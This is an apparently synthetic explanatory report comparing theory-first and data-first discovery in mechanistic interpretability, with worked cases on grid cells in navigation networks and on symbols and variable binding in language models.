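# Theory-First and Data-First Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability

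## What theory-first and data-first mean, and what would count as replication

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by studying its internal parts. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Engineers choose the training procedure that sets the weights, but nobody designs the method the trained network uses to do its job, and the weights come with no description of it. Much of the early work was on networks that recognise images. Researchers now mainly study language models, the kind of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

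In theory-first work, researchers take their hypothesis, measure or categories from an existing theory, often one about human or animal minds, before looking inside the network. In data-first work, they start with few categories, look for structure in the network, and explain it afterwards. It is hard to determine whether the starting point affects how well a finding holds up, because the word "finding" covers several claims that need different evidence.

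### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each vector passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds to it. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

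The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Because the layers only add to it, its content after layer $\ell$ is a plain sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write in a form close to this:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the vector for the token itself, and the two terms in brackets are the contributions from the two halves of layer $k$. Researchers can therefore split the computation into contributions from separate components, apart from a rescaling step that the equation omits.

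The first half of a layer consists of attention heads. For each token position, a head computes a weight for each earlier position and moves information from there to the current one. The second half, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a larger set of hidden units, called neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and shrinks the result back. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things, which makes them less convenient to study. So researchers also look for features, which are directions or units in activation space that they take to represent one property, and for circuits, which are subsets of components and connections said to carry out a particular task.

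### What the standard experiments can show

The experiment that takes the least work is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen property from activations. If a probe can tell from layer 12 whether a sentence is in the past tense, that information is decodable there, but the network may not use it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite work showing that models encode linguistic properties that their training task never required. Probes also have a limitation that matters a good deal for theory-first research. They can find only concepts that somebody has already defined and labelled, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

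To learn whether the network needs a component, researchers ablate it. They remove the component or replace its output with a neutral value, then see what changes. Barez and colleagues give a simple score for the result.

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{\text{performance with the component ablated}}{\text{performance of the full model}}$$

If a model gets 90 of 100 test sentences right, and 30 after one head is ablated, the score is 1 − 30/90, or about 0.67. The score means little without a comparison, so they advise also ablating random components of the same size. The score can understate a head's importance, because later parts of a transformer sometimes compensate for the missing head. It can also overstate it, and Hu and colleagues describe a precedent in zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region stops the bird's song at once because it disturbs other circuits downstream, but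 the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region.

In activation patching, researchers run the model on "the capital of Italy is", save an activation, and insert it into a run on "the capital of France is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, that activation carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. The experiment doesn't detect information the prompts share, such as that the answer should be a city.

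To test a circuit, researchers do the reverse of ablation. They leave only the circuit intact, neutralise the rest of the model and measure the remaining performance. If the circuit alone gets 72 of the 100 sentences right and the full model gets 90, the circuit's faithfulness is 72/90, or 0.8. This figure depends on how the researchers neutralise the rest, and a circuit that matches the model well on average can match it badly on single examples, according to results that Sharkey and colleagues review.

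Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to push it towards a concept. If adding a "refusal" vector makes a model decline harmless requests, the vector is enough to change its behaviour. This doesn't show whether the model normally relies on that direction, or whether it also represents refusal in other ways.

### Two routes to one attention head

Suppose a language model is given the text "Ana put the key in the drawer and went out. When she came back for it, she opened the" and continues with "drawer". Suppose also that two teams set out to explain this continuation.

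The first team begins with object permanence, the developmental psychology term for understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight. They write several hundred pairs of stories that differ only in whether the object ends up hidden or in plain view, and train a probe to tell the two apart. The probe works best at layer nine. They trace its signal to a single attention head, and when they ablate that head, the model no longer produces "drawer". They report that the model has a form of object permanence.

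The second team starts without a hypothesis about hidden objects. They run ordinary web text through the same model, record where every head attends, and notice a head in layer nine that repeatedly attends to the noun after "in the". Its strongest examples include drawers and boxes, but also football leagues and email folders. When they ablate the head, the model no longer produces "drawer", as in the first team's experiment, and they name it a location head.

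The teams now have the same head and the same drop in accuracy, but they predict different responses to new examples. If the head tracks hidden things, it should stay inactive for a key in a glass box and for a team in a league. If it tracks nouns after "in the", it should activate for both.

Theory can enter a study through the question, the stimuli, the measure and the label that researchers attach afterwards. It entered the first team's study through all four. The second team kept theory out of the question and mostly out of the stimuli. But they chose to record attention heads, which assumes that heads are the right unit to study, and they came up with the label "location" themselves after looking at a list of drawers and leagues.

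Real studies also fall between these extremes. Circuit research usually counts as data-first, yet it normally begins with people defining a task for the model, a step that Sharkey and colleagues class as concept-based. They also cite an experiment in which annotators interpreted directions in BERT, an early language model, by looking at the inputs that activated each one most strongly. The annotators read markedly different meanings into the same direction depending on which dataset the inputs came from. Even methods that learn features without labels assume in advance that few features are active at once, an idea with roots in neuroscience.

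Several authors make roughly the same distinction under other names. Sharkey and colleagues contrast reverse engineering, which starts from components and looks for their roles, with concept-based interpretability, which starts from roles and looks for the components that fill them. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, distinguish concepts that researchers supply before the analysis from concepts they discover during it. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, argue that starting from candidate algorithms is ad hoc, and that a good match with a candidate does not guarantee that the model runs it. They add that starting from a circuit allows a more rigorous search, but interpreting the circuit's parts still takes much manual work.

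### Marr's levels and the traditions in neuroscience

The contrast between theory-first and data-first discovery comes from neuroscience. The neuroscientist David Marr held that any information-processing system needs to be explained at three levels. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with a cash register. The computational level is the problem the system solves, which for the register is adding prices. The algorithmic level is how the system represents the numbers and what steps it takes. For instance, it might use decimal digits and add them from the right, carrying when a column passes nine. The implementation level is the physical mechanism that carries out those steps, such as gears or silicon. Many algorithms can add, and many devices can run the same algorithm, so an answer at one level narrows the possible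 answers at the others but doesn't determine them.

Researchers can read every weight and activation in a neural network and still not know the middle level, the algorithm. For example, a small transformer trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect. People might solve such sums by adding and carrying, so a team could reasonably have guessed that the network did the same and searched for the wrong algorithm.

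Neuroscientists have long disagreed about which level should come first, and *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience* (Van Bree, 2023) describes the positions. Bottom-up researchers map the parts and let biology limit the possible algorithms. They argue that this makes them less dependent on inherited, possibly mistaken categories of mind. Top-down researchers reply that seeking an explanation before specifying the capacity is like seeking an answer before asking the question. Middle-out researchers test rival algorithms against brain data and work outwards from there.

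Both approaches can disappoint. Data-first work produced a complete map of the neurons and connections in the worm *C. elegans*, but the map did not by itself explain how the worm behaves. Theory-first work may ask a question too big for the available instruments to answer. *Top-down and bottom-up neuroscience* (Rosas, Luppi and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches to target shooting. Bottom-up shots land close together but perhaps far from the target, while top-down shots are aimed at the target but scatter. The paper's bottom-up example is Eric Kandel, who won a Nobel Prize for studying memory as a sea slug's habituation to repeated prodding, which some would still call remote from human memory.

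The older labels "top-down" and "bottom-up" fit interpretability awkwardly because researchers use them in different ways. He et al. call all of mechanistic interpretability bottom-up and use "top-down" for representation engineering, which locates and edits concepts in a model's activations. Sun and Toneva find both kinds of work within mechanistic interpretability. Rosas et al. use "top-down" to describe an interest in big questions. "Theory-first" and "data-first" are narrower terms that describe only what researchers had decided before they looked at the data.

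### Effect, mechanism and interpretation

The example of the invented head in layer nine contains three different claims. The claim that removing the head stops the model from predicting "drawer" describes an effect, which is a measured result. The claim that the head copies the noun after "in the" describes a mechanism, the computation said to produce the effect. Calling that computation "object permanence" is an interpretation, a theoretical name for it. A second laboratory might fail to reproduce the effect. If the effect does replicate, the head might still only pass on what an earlier layer had worked out. Even if the head copies nouns as described, this might have nothing to do with understanding objects.

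Most overstatement happens when researchers move from one of these claims to the next. An ablation shows that a component matters, but the same drop in performance usually fits several accounts of what the component does. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers first state the operation they think the component performs, then derive which quantities an intervention should change, when it should change them, and which it should leave alone. Van Bree sets a still higher standard for a mechanism, requiring an account of how specific parts interact to carry out an algorithm. Good prediction is not enough, since a speedometer's pointer predicts a car's speed very well but plays no part in moving the car. Interpretability researchers have no agreed standard because, as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes, they do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic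 description". Sharkey and colleagues say that treating hypotheses as conclusions has been common in the field.

Several different mechanisms may pass even strict causal tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to enumerate its circuits. Starting from circuits, they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of 535.8 consistent ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places where the network might implement them. Both algorithms passed the causal test perfectly, in a total of 159 placements.

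Neither starting point singled out one explanation. This was a toy network, and the number of competing explanations fell when the researchers trained networks on several logic gates at once, so a large model trained on many tasks may have fewer of them. But they still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Having so many explanations matters a great deal to anyone who wants to claim that a network works the way a theory of mind or brain describes, though perhaps not to someone who only wants to predict or control a model.

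### The kinds of replication

Replication means finding the same effect or mechanism again in another model, with another method or by another team. Testing another model helps rule out accidents of one training run, but it is not obvious what "the same" should mean across models. Attention heads are numbered arbitrarily, so the first head in layer three may do different jobs in two models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five ways in which components might correspond: by function, when they appear in training, position, relations to other components, and the region of weight space they occupy.

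Trott tested two of these on heads that attend to the previous token, using Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds per size. The heads tended to emerge at around 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens, regardless of size or seed. Their positions in the network varied much more. A claim about when these heads form would therefore have replicated, but a claim about their position would have replicated only in part.

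An effect can also replicate across model families when its mechanism does not. GPT-2 and Pythia models can both complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Earlier research that Sun and Toneva draw on found that the small and medium versions of GPT-2 used the same circuit, while Pythia models of different sizes shared a different one. Sun and Toneva's own similarity score is consistent with this, averaging 0.13 between the two families and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Barez and colleagues make a similar distinction between weak universality, where separately trained models converge on the same algorithm, and strong universality, where their internal representations converge too. The evidence for weak universality is better.

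Using a second method guards against findings that are artifacts of the first. Patching results, for example, can change with how researchers corrupt the input and score the output. Having a second team repeat the work guards against slips and unreported choices. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an automated evaluator that reran an AI research agent's study of how a model predicts acronyms. The evaluator recovered an overlapping circuit, but that circuit scored 0.72 in all three reruns instead of the reported 0.66.

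Replicating an interpretation requires tests that distinguish it from rival accounts. Finding the head in layer nine in fifty models would not strengthen the case for object permanence, because the rival account predicts the same result. New tests on which the two accounts disagree, such as the glass box, would help if they favored the same account each time.

This report covers nine cases, five nearer the theory-first end and four nearer the data-first end. It uses these cases because they are well documented, often with follow-up work by other groups, so they are not a random sample. Famous results attract both replication and criticism, so the share of these results that held up does not give a success rate for either approach.

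## Grid cells in networks trained to navigate

Neuroscientists had known about grid cells for 13 years before anyone reported similar units in a recurrent network trained to navigate, so the researchers who looked for them knew exactly what they were trying to find. This makes the case firmly theory-first. It is also unusually easy to check, because the networks are tiny compared with language models and critics can train thousands of them.

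### Place cells, grid cells and path integration

A place cell is a neuron in the hippocampus that fires when an animal is in one or a few particular spots. Grid cells lie in a neighbouring region, the medial entorhinal cortex. Each grid cell fires at many spots, which form a lattice of equilateral triangles across the floor. Researchers call the lattice hexagonal because every spot has six nearest neighbours. Grid cells come in groups called modules. Within a module, the cells' lattices have the same spacing and orientation and differ only by a shift. A rodent has a handful of modules, and the spacing grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one to the next.

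An animal walking in the dark can track its position by adding up its own movements, a process called path integration. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, explain why grid cells suit this job. With one place cell per spot, updating is easy, since the active cell and a step north together determine the next cell, but a large area needs a great many cells. Cells that each fire at several random spots cover more ground, but the active cell and the step then no longer determine the next cell. Grid cells in a module also fire at several spots, but wherever cell A fires, cell B fires one step to the north, so a single rule works everywhere. Several modules together can then distinguish places that a single module cannot.

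### The first reports

In older models, theorists set the connections by hand to produce grid patterns. Such a model can show how the patterns might work, but not why a brain would develop them. Training seemed to offer a fairer test, because researchers could specify the task and see what the network learned.

In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained a recurrent network, which updates an internal state at every time step. The network had 100 units and was trained to output a simulated animal's x- and y-coordinates from its speed and direction. They then mapped each unit's average activity across the arena and sorted the maps by eye. Some looked like grids, and others looked like bands or like the maps of the brain's border cells, which fire along walls. They reported that the grids were square in a square arena, whereas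 a rat's are triangular even in a square box. They also reported that grids appeared only when training included noise and a penalty on activity, meant to represent the energy neurons use to fire.

Two months later, Banino and colleagues at DeepMind published a larger network in *Nature*. They trained it to output the activity of simulated place cells, each with a Gaussian response around its own location. They used a grid score, which is high when a unit's activity map matches itself after a 60-degree rotation but not after a 30-degree one. They presented grids as something a generic network develops when it learns to path-integrate. Edvard Moser, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering grid cells, called the paper "very exciting" in Kwon's *Artificial Intelligence Mimics Navigation Cells in the Brain*.

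In *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, Li, Deng and Wang (2020) later reported grid-like behaviour even in networks with non-spatial tasks. Either grids are useful for many kinds of task, or the criterion for identifying them is too loose. The second explanation looks right for Banino's network, because Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) found in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* that its units scored no higher than maps of smoothed random noise.

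Sorscher and colleagues first presented a better result of their own in 2019. They used a simple recurrent network, prevented its units' activity from going below zero, and gave the target place cells an inhibitory surround, so that each target was high at its centre and dipped below baseline in a ring around it. With both changes, the network developed very regular hexagonal grids, and the same changes worked in three different architectures. The surround without the limit on activity gave irregular patterns, and broad targets without a surround gave square grids.

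### Eleven thousand networks

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete asked how often a network that learns to path-integrate also develops grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks, varying the architecture, optimiser, output target and many other settings. A network passed the navigation test if its position error was below 10 cm in an arena 2.2 m across. The test for grid cells was lenient, since one unit with a grid score above 0.8 was enough. They also concentrated the search on settings close to those that had produced grid cells before.

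Most of the networks learned to path-integrate, but few had even one grid-like unit. The overall percentage depends on which settings the researchers sampled, so the breakdown by target is more useful. Grids did not emerge when the target was x-y coordinates, polar coordinates or Gaussian place cells. They emerged when the target had a surround, and almost only with the version called a "difference of softmaxes", which subtracts a wide bump from a narrow one after scaling each so that its total across the place cells is one.

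Earlier papers had described the target as a plain difference of two Gaussians of equal height, although their code used softmaxes. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the target as described, they got no grids. They also tried 1,086 runs with unequal heights, in the range where Sorscher's theory predicted grids. One run beat the softmax version, but two others with the same settings and different random seeds did badly.

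Even the successful networks differed from brains. Almost all had a single module, whose spacing depended on the width researchers had chosen for the targets. When Schaeffer and colleagues made the targets more like real place cells, with varied widths and several firing spots each, the networks located the animal just as accurately but had no grid cells.

### How the target brings in the grid

The theory of Sorscher and colleagues explains these results rather well. Let $g$ be a list of one unit's activity at every location in the arena, and let the matrix $P$ hold the target place cells' activities at the same locations. The theory looks for the $g$ that minimises

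$$\lVert P - g g^{\top} P \rVert^2 + \sigma(g) \quad \text{subject to } g^{\top} g = 1$$

The first term is the error in reconstructing the place cells' activity from the unit's, the second penalises negative activity, and neither includes the animal's velocity.

To make the error small, $g$ must match the strongest pattern in $PP^{\top}$, a table of how similar the place-cell code is at each pair of locations. If the place cells all have the same shape and cover the floor evenly, similarity depends only on the displacement between two locations. The candidate patterns are then waves, which look like parallel stripes across the floor, and the shape of the target determines which stripes are strongest. For a Gaussian target of width $s$, a wave of frequency $k$ has strength proportional to $e^{-s^2k^2}$. This is greatest at $k = 0$, which means uniform activity and no stripes at all. For a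 centre of width $s_E$ minus a surround of width $s_I$, scaled so that their totals cancel, the strength is proportional to

$$\left(e^{-s_E^2 k^2/2} - e^{-s_I^2 k^2/2}\right)^2$$

This is zero at $k = 0$ and peaks further out. With a centre of 12 cm and a surround of 24 cm, the strongest stripes repeat about every 78 cm. Doubling both widths doubles that to about 157 cm. (With two Gaussians of equal height the totals don't cancel, because the wider one is bigger overall. Uniform activity wins again, and this is why the target described in the papers failed.)

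Stripes of the favoured wavelength can run in any direction, so many combinations rebuild the place cells equally well. The penalty on negative activity favours three sets of stripes at 60 degrees to one another, which overlap to form a hexagonal grid. Choosing widths of 12 and 24 cm therefore sets the grid's spacing and almost entirely determines the grid itself.

This can happen unintentionally. Grid cells send signals to place cells in the brain, so place cells are a reasonable output target, and inhibitory surrounds are common elsewhere in the nervous system. But real place cells have no such surround, and adding one to the targets did not improve navigation. The argument for adding one was that grids then appeared. Control networks with the same targets but no velocity input show the problem. Sorscher and colleagues had trained some, and these networks developed grids even though they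 could not path-integrate.

### The reply and the rejoinder

Sorscher and colleagues replied in November 2022, in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*. They objected to the suggestion that their work had involved hidden fine-tuning, and argued that their theory already covered the new results. They showed that grids persisted for target widths from 11 to 13 cm, and released code that produced lattices from Gaussian targets. In their 2023 paper, they argued more generally that the place-cell targets are only a way of exploring networks that path-integrate, and that any stable spatial signals with the same correlations would also produce grids. That is true, but it does not establish whether the brain contains such signals.

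Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, reran the width test from 8 to 20 cm with networks as large as Sorscher's, and grids again appeared at some widths but not others. The new Gaussian code used a different architecture, in which training randomly switched off half the units in one layer. With little or no such dropout, the square lattices disappeared and navigation was no worse. The rejoinder also found a gap in the theory, since forbidding negative activity raised the scores for square grids as well as hexagonal ones, often within the same network.

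Fine-tuning is the weaker objection because, as Dorrell and Whittington point out, the brain could simply use the settings that work. They consider the unrealistic surround a more serious problem. Much of the remaining disagreement is about wording. The highlights of the 2023 paper attribute hexagonal grids to path integration and nonnegative firing without mentioning the surround, while the short summary printed beside them calls the surround essential.

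Both sides agree that grids can arise in trained networks, and the critics reproduced the main 2019 result. *Learning grid cells by predictive coding* (2024) also obtained grids using a different learning method, though again from targets with a surround. The claim that path integration is enough to produce grids did not hold up.

### Grids without place-cell targets

The path-integration task seems to explain why grid cells share an orientation better than it explains why their lattices are hexagonal. When researchers optimise only for a good code of position, using a surround or a similar device, they can get hexagonal units, but the lattices fall into two groups rotated 30 degrees from each other, a split not seen in animals. When the network must also path-integrate, the lattices line up as they do in a real module.

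Other work dispenses with place-cell targets and rewards general properties of the code. Dorrell and Whittington compared four such objectives, all with nonnegative activity and a limit on its total strength. Under a "linear" objective, the code keeps earning reward for separating places that are already easy to tell apart. Under a "nonlinear" one that reward runs out, so the code improves on the pairs it still confuses. With few neurons, the best codes were these:

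| | Linear objective | Nonlinear objective |
|---|---|---|
| No path integration | Place cells | Place cells with several random firing spots |
| Path integration | One grid module | Several grid modules |

With plenty of neurons, ordinary place cells performed best in all four conditions. This comparison is better evidence than another network that develops grids, because it also shows when grids should be absent. It is consistent with a 2023 study in which Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks without place-cell targets and obtained several grid modules, which the earlier networks had not produced.

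So grids can arise without a target that contains them, given the right combination of constraints. But the researchers chose those constraints knowing what they hoped to find, and some of the constraints have the same effect as the surround. One popular addition rewards a network for keeping the distances between its activity patterns for nearby places proportional to the distances between the places themselves. Dorrell and Whittington show that a version of this reward favours a particular band of wavelengths, and that a width the researcher chooses sets the band.

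Researchers continue to report spontaneous grids. *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025) reports hexagonal patterns in a network that path-integrates and predicts its own future sensory state. This claim is much like those of 2018 and needs the same checks: a wide sweep of settings and a comparison with smoothed noise. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) addresses a problem that Sorscher and colleagues had left for later, how to get grid cells and place cells to develop in one model. Connecting a network that develops grid cells to one that develops place cells did not work. In the model that did work, place cells appeared before grid cells, as they do in young animals.

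### What the networks say about the brain

One way to compare a network with a brain is to predict the activity of recorded neurons from the network's units. Sorscher and colleagues did this for 778 neurons recorded in rats, and their network predicted the neurons' firing maps almost as well as another rat's neurons did. But Banino's network did about as well, despite its noise-like grids, and so did random patterns that matched only the average and the correlations of the real firing maps. Doing well on this test is therefore very weak evidence about how the brain navigates. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that networks with more varied activity score higher simply because the regression has more distinct patterns to combine, and they found early evidence that variety and score are correlated.

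Brains and trained networks also appear to use different mechanisms for path integration. In the leading account of the brain, some grid cells also respond to the animal's direction of movement, and these cells shift the pattern of activity as the animal moves. The connections neuroscientists have measured between these cells fit that account. In standard trained networks, according to studies that Dorrell and Whittington review, units with striped firing maps do most of the path integration, and the network can work without its grid cells. This is hard to reconcile with an ablation by Sorscher and colleagues, in which removing the most grid-like units damaged navigation much more than removing the least grid-like ones.

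The best evidence that grid cells serve path integration comes from animals. Mice lacking a certain receptor in and around the entorhinal cortex are worse at path integration, and their grid cells are disrupted while their other spatial cells still work. Dorrell and Whittington call the behavioural evidence specific and strong. Sorscher and colleagues, citing the same experiment, were more cautious because it is hard to disturb grid cells and nothing else. It is still unclear why brains use grids at all, since no model derived from a task yet reproduces all of the hexagonal lattices, the alignment within modules, the multiple modules and the direction-sensitive grid cells.

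## Symbols and variable binding in language models

The search for symbols in language models is also theory-first. Researchers who looked for grid cells knew what one would look like on a map of the arena, but nobody has such a picture of a symbol. Researchers must therefore first work out what form a symbol could take in a list of numbers, and they took most of their answer from cognitive science.

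A model that reads "cats chase dogs" needs to represent the three words and also who is chasing whom. If it just added up a vector for each word, "dogs chase cats" would get the same total, because addition ignores order. This is an instance of the binding problem, the question of how a system keeps track of which role or property belongs to which object. Brains face it too, since someone who sees a green square and a blue circle has to avoid remembering a blue square. An ordinary computer program solves the problem with variables. It stores "cats" under the name "subject" and "dogs" under "object", and the same two names work for any other pair of animals.

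### Whether networks need symbols

Cognitive scientists have disagreed since the 1980s about whether neural networks need anything like variables. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos et al., 2026) describes the two main camps. Eliminativists think the success of neural networks makes symbols unnecessary in theories of the mind, except as a rough and often misleading summary. Implementationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, think a network can behave like a symbol system only by building one inside itself. In 1988, Paul Smolensky, one of McCoy's co-authors, proposed a position between the two. This view, called limitivism, holds that networks approach a symbol system without exactly becoming one.

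The dispute is hard to settle without agreement on what a symbol is. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) gives two testable criteria. The code for a variable should stay the same whatever the variable's value, and the variable should work as a pointer to a value stored elsewhere.

### Tensor product representations

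In 1990 Smolensky proposed a way to store variables in vectors. Each position in a structure, such as "subject", has a role vector $r$. Each thing that can occupy a position, such as "cats", has a filler vector $f$. To bind the two, one takes their outer product, the table of every number in $f$ multiplied by every number in $r$. The representation of the whole sentence is the sum of these tables:

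$$x = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$$

Take (2, 1) for cats, (0, 3) for dogs, (1, 0) for subject and (1, 1) for object. Leaving out the verb, "cats chase dogs" becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\3&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\4&3\end{pmatrix}$$

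"Dogs chase cats" gives a different table, with rows (2, 2) and (4, 1). To find the subject, one needs a vector that gives 1 when multiplied with the subject role and 0 with the object role. Here that vector is (1, −1), and it recovers cats:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\4&3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) notes that such a vector always exists if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

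The subject vector resembles a variable because the same vector works for every noun. A network could also tell the two sentences apart by memorising a separate vector for each combination, such as cats-as-subject and dogs-as-subject. Those vectors need not have anything in common, so the network would have no general code for "subject". Much of the evidence below depends on distinguishing these two possibilities.

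### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied short texts that place two people in different cities, for instance Alice in the French capital and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They proposed that a model attaches one abstract tag, a binding ID, to both Alice and France, and a different one to both Bob and Thailand. When the question is where Bob lives, the model looks for the country whose tag matches Bob's. They also proposed that the tag is a vector that the model simply adds, so that the activation for country $a$ in pair $k$ is

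$$\Gamma(a, k) = f(a) + b(k)$$

If this is right, subtracting the average activation for the first country from the average for the second should cancel out the particular countries and leave the difference between the two tags. Feng and Steinhardt estimated this difference in LLaMA 30B and used it to swap the tags on France and Thailand. Accuracy, scored against the original text, fell from 0.99 to 0.00 for questions about the first person and from 1.00 to 0.03 for questions about the second. Swapping the tags on the two people had much the same effect. When they swapped both sets, so that the pairs matched again, accuracy returned to 0.97 and 0.99. Random vectors had almost no effect. The double swap is the most convincing result, because a second edit would not repair activations that the first had merely damaged.

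Binding IDs appeared in every sufficiently large LLaMA and Pythia model tested, and tags taken from one task worked in others. So the tags are abstract and reusable, as the theory requires. But one question-answering task relied on a different mechanism, and the tags are not tensor products. They don't need to be, because a transformer keeps a separate vector for each token, so Alice and France can each carry a copy of the same tag without getting mixed up with Bob and Thailand. Smolensky was addressing the harder problem of storing several pairs in one vector.

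### Heads that work on abstract variables

Yang and colleagues studied a task in which the model must continue a pattern of arbitrary tokens. After "iac, ilege, iac" and "ptest, yi, ptest", the correct continuation of "ks, ixe" is "ks". This prompt follows the rule ABA, and others follow ABB. Psychologists have used patterns like these to argue that people process symbols, since the tokens themselves give no clue to the answer. Llama-3.1 70B got 95% right after two examples.

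Yang and colleagues hypothesized that three groups of attention heads perform the task in sequence. Early "symbol abstraction heads" turn each token into a variable, A or B, depending on which tokens in the example match. "Symbolic induction heads" in the middle layers predict the next variable. Late "retrieval heads" retrieve the token that the variable stands for. Yang and colleagues adapted the first stage from an architecture designed for relational reasoning and the second from induction heads, which continue repeated sequences of literal tokens.

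To find heads that carry variables, they patched activations between two prompts with the same correct answer. One prompt followed the rule ABA, so the answer was the first token of the last example, and the other followed ABB, so the answer was the second token. If a patched activation carries the variable, the model should switch to the other token in its own prompt, which is wrong for both prompts. Patching had this effect in early layers at the end of each example and in middle layers at the end of the prompt. A similar test for literal tokens identified later heads.

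Ablating the highest-scoring heads of any of the three types quickly brought the probability of the right answer to zero. Ablating the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers did so only when almost every head had been ablated. Yang and colleagues also trained a decoder to tell ABA from ABB using the outputs of the first two groups. It was more than 98% accurate on prompts with entirely different tokens, which is good evidence for a code that doesn't depend on the values. But the outputs also contained traces of the particular tokens, so they were not purely abstract.

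The mechanism has replicated in other models. Yang and colleagues found all three types of head in Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models, though GPT-2 models, which did badly at the task, had no clear abstraction heads. Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit* traces the three stages in three model families. When the model had seen only one example, patching in activations from prompts with more examples raised accuracy from 17% to 88%. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) studies networks trained from scratch on a similar task. With small vocabularies and few rules, the networks first relied on simple statistics and developed the symbolic mechanism only after further training. The mechanism did not depend on special features of the architecture.

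The label "symbolic" is less well supported than the mechanism itself. Scores for symbolic induction heads were almost unrelated to those for ordinary induction heads (a correlation of 0.11), but they correlated at 0.86 with scores for heads that produce "function vectors", which earlier researchers had described as compact representations of a task. Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and function vector heads are essentially the same. A second abstract by Wessel, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, is nearly identical to the first and gives the same patching results, but its title uses "symbolic" where the first uses "compositional".

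Yang and colleagues also found the three stages in letter-string analogies and in verbal analogies based on synonyms and antonyms. But for verbal analogies, the heads' scores correlated weakly or even negatively across relations and tasks. The model seems to go through the same three stages with partly different heads, which is less uniform than a program that applies one procedure to any content.

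### Fitting a symbolic equation to a network

McCoy and colleagues tested tensor products more directly, with a method called DISCOVER. They take the vector $E$ that a network computes for an input and approximate it with an equation:

$$E \approx W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

The researchers decide which fillers and roles each input contains. They then train the filler vectors, the role vectors, $W$ and $b$ so that the equation matches the network's vectors as closely as possible. Finally, they replace the network's vector with the equation's vector and check whether the rest of the network still produces the right output.

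The first experiments used small recurrent networks that reverse lists of letters. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends, the equation gave at least 99.98% accuracy in all ten networks. Counting only from the left worked poorly, as did giving every letter the same role, which discards the order.

The largest test used GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of code, and three ways of rewriting sentences. McCoy and colleagues replaced the vectors for the whole problem, at every token and layer. On each task, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's. They then edited single parts of the model's own vectors. For "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the equation's term for "polite" as an adjective of the object and added the term for "polite"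 as an adjective of the subject. GPT-OSS then responded as if the input were "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%. These edits are better evidence than the replacements because they act on vectors that the model computed itself.

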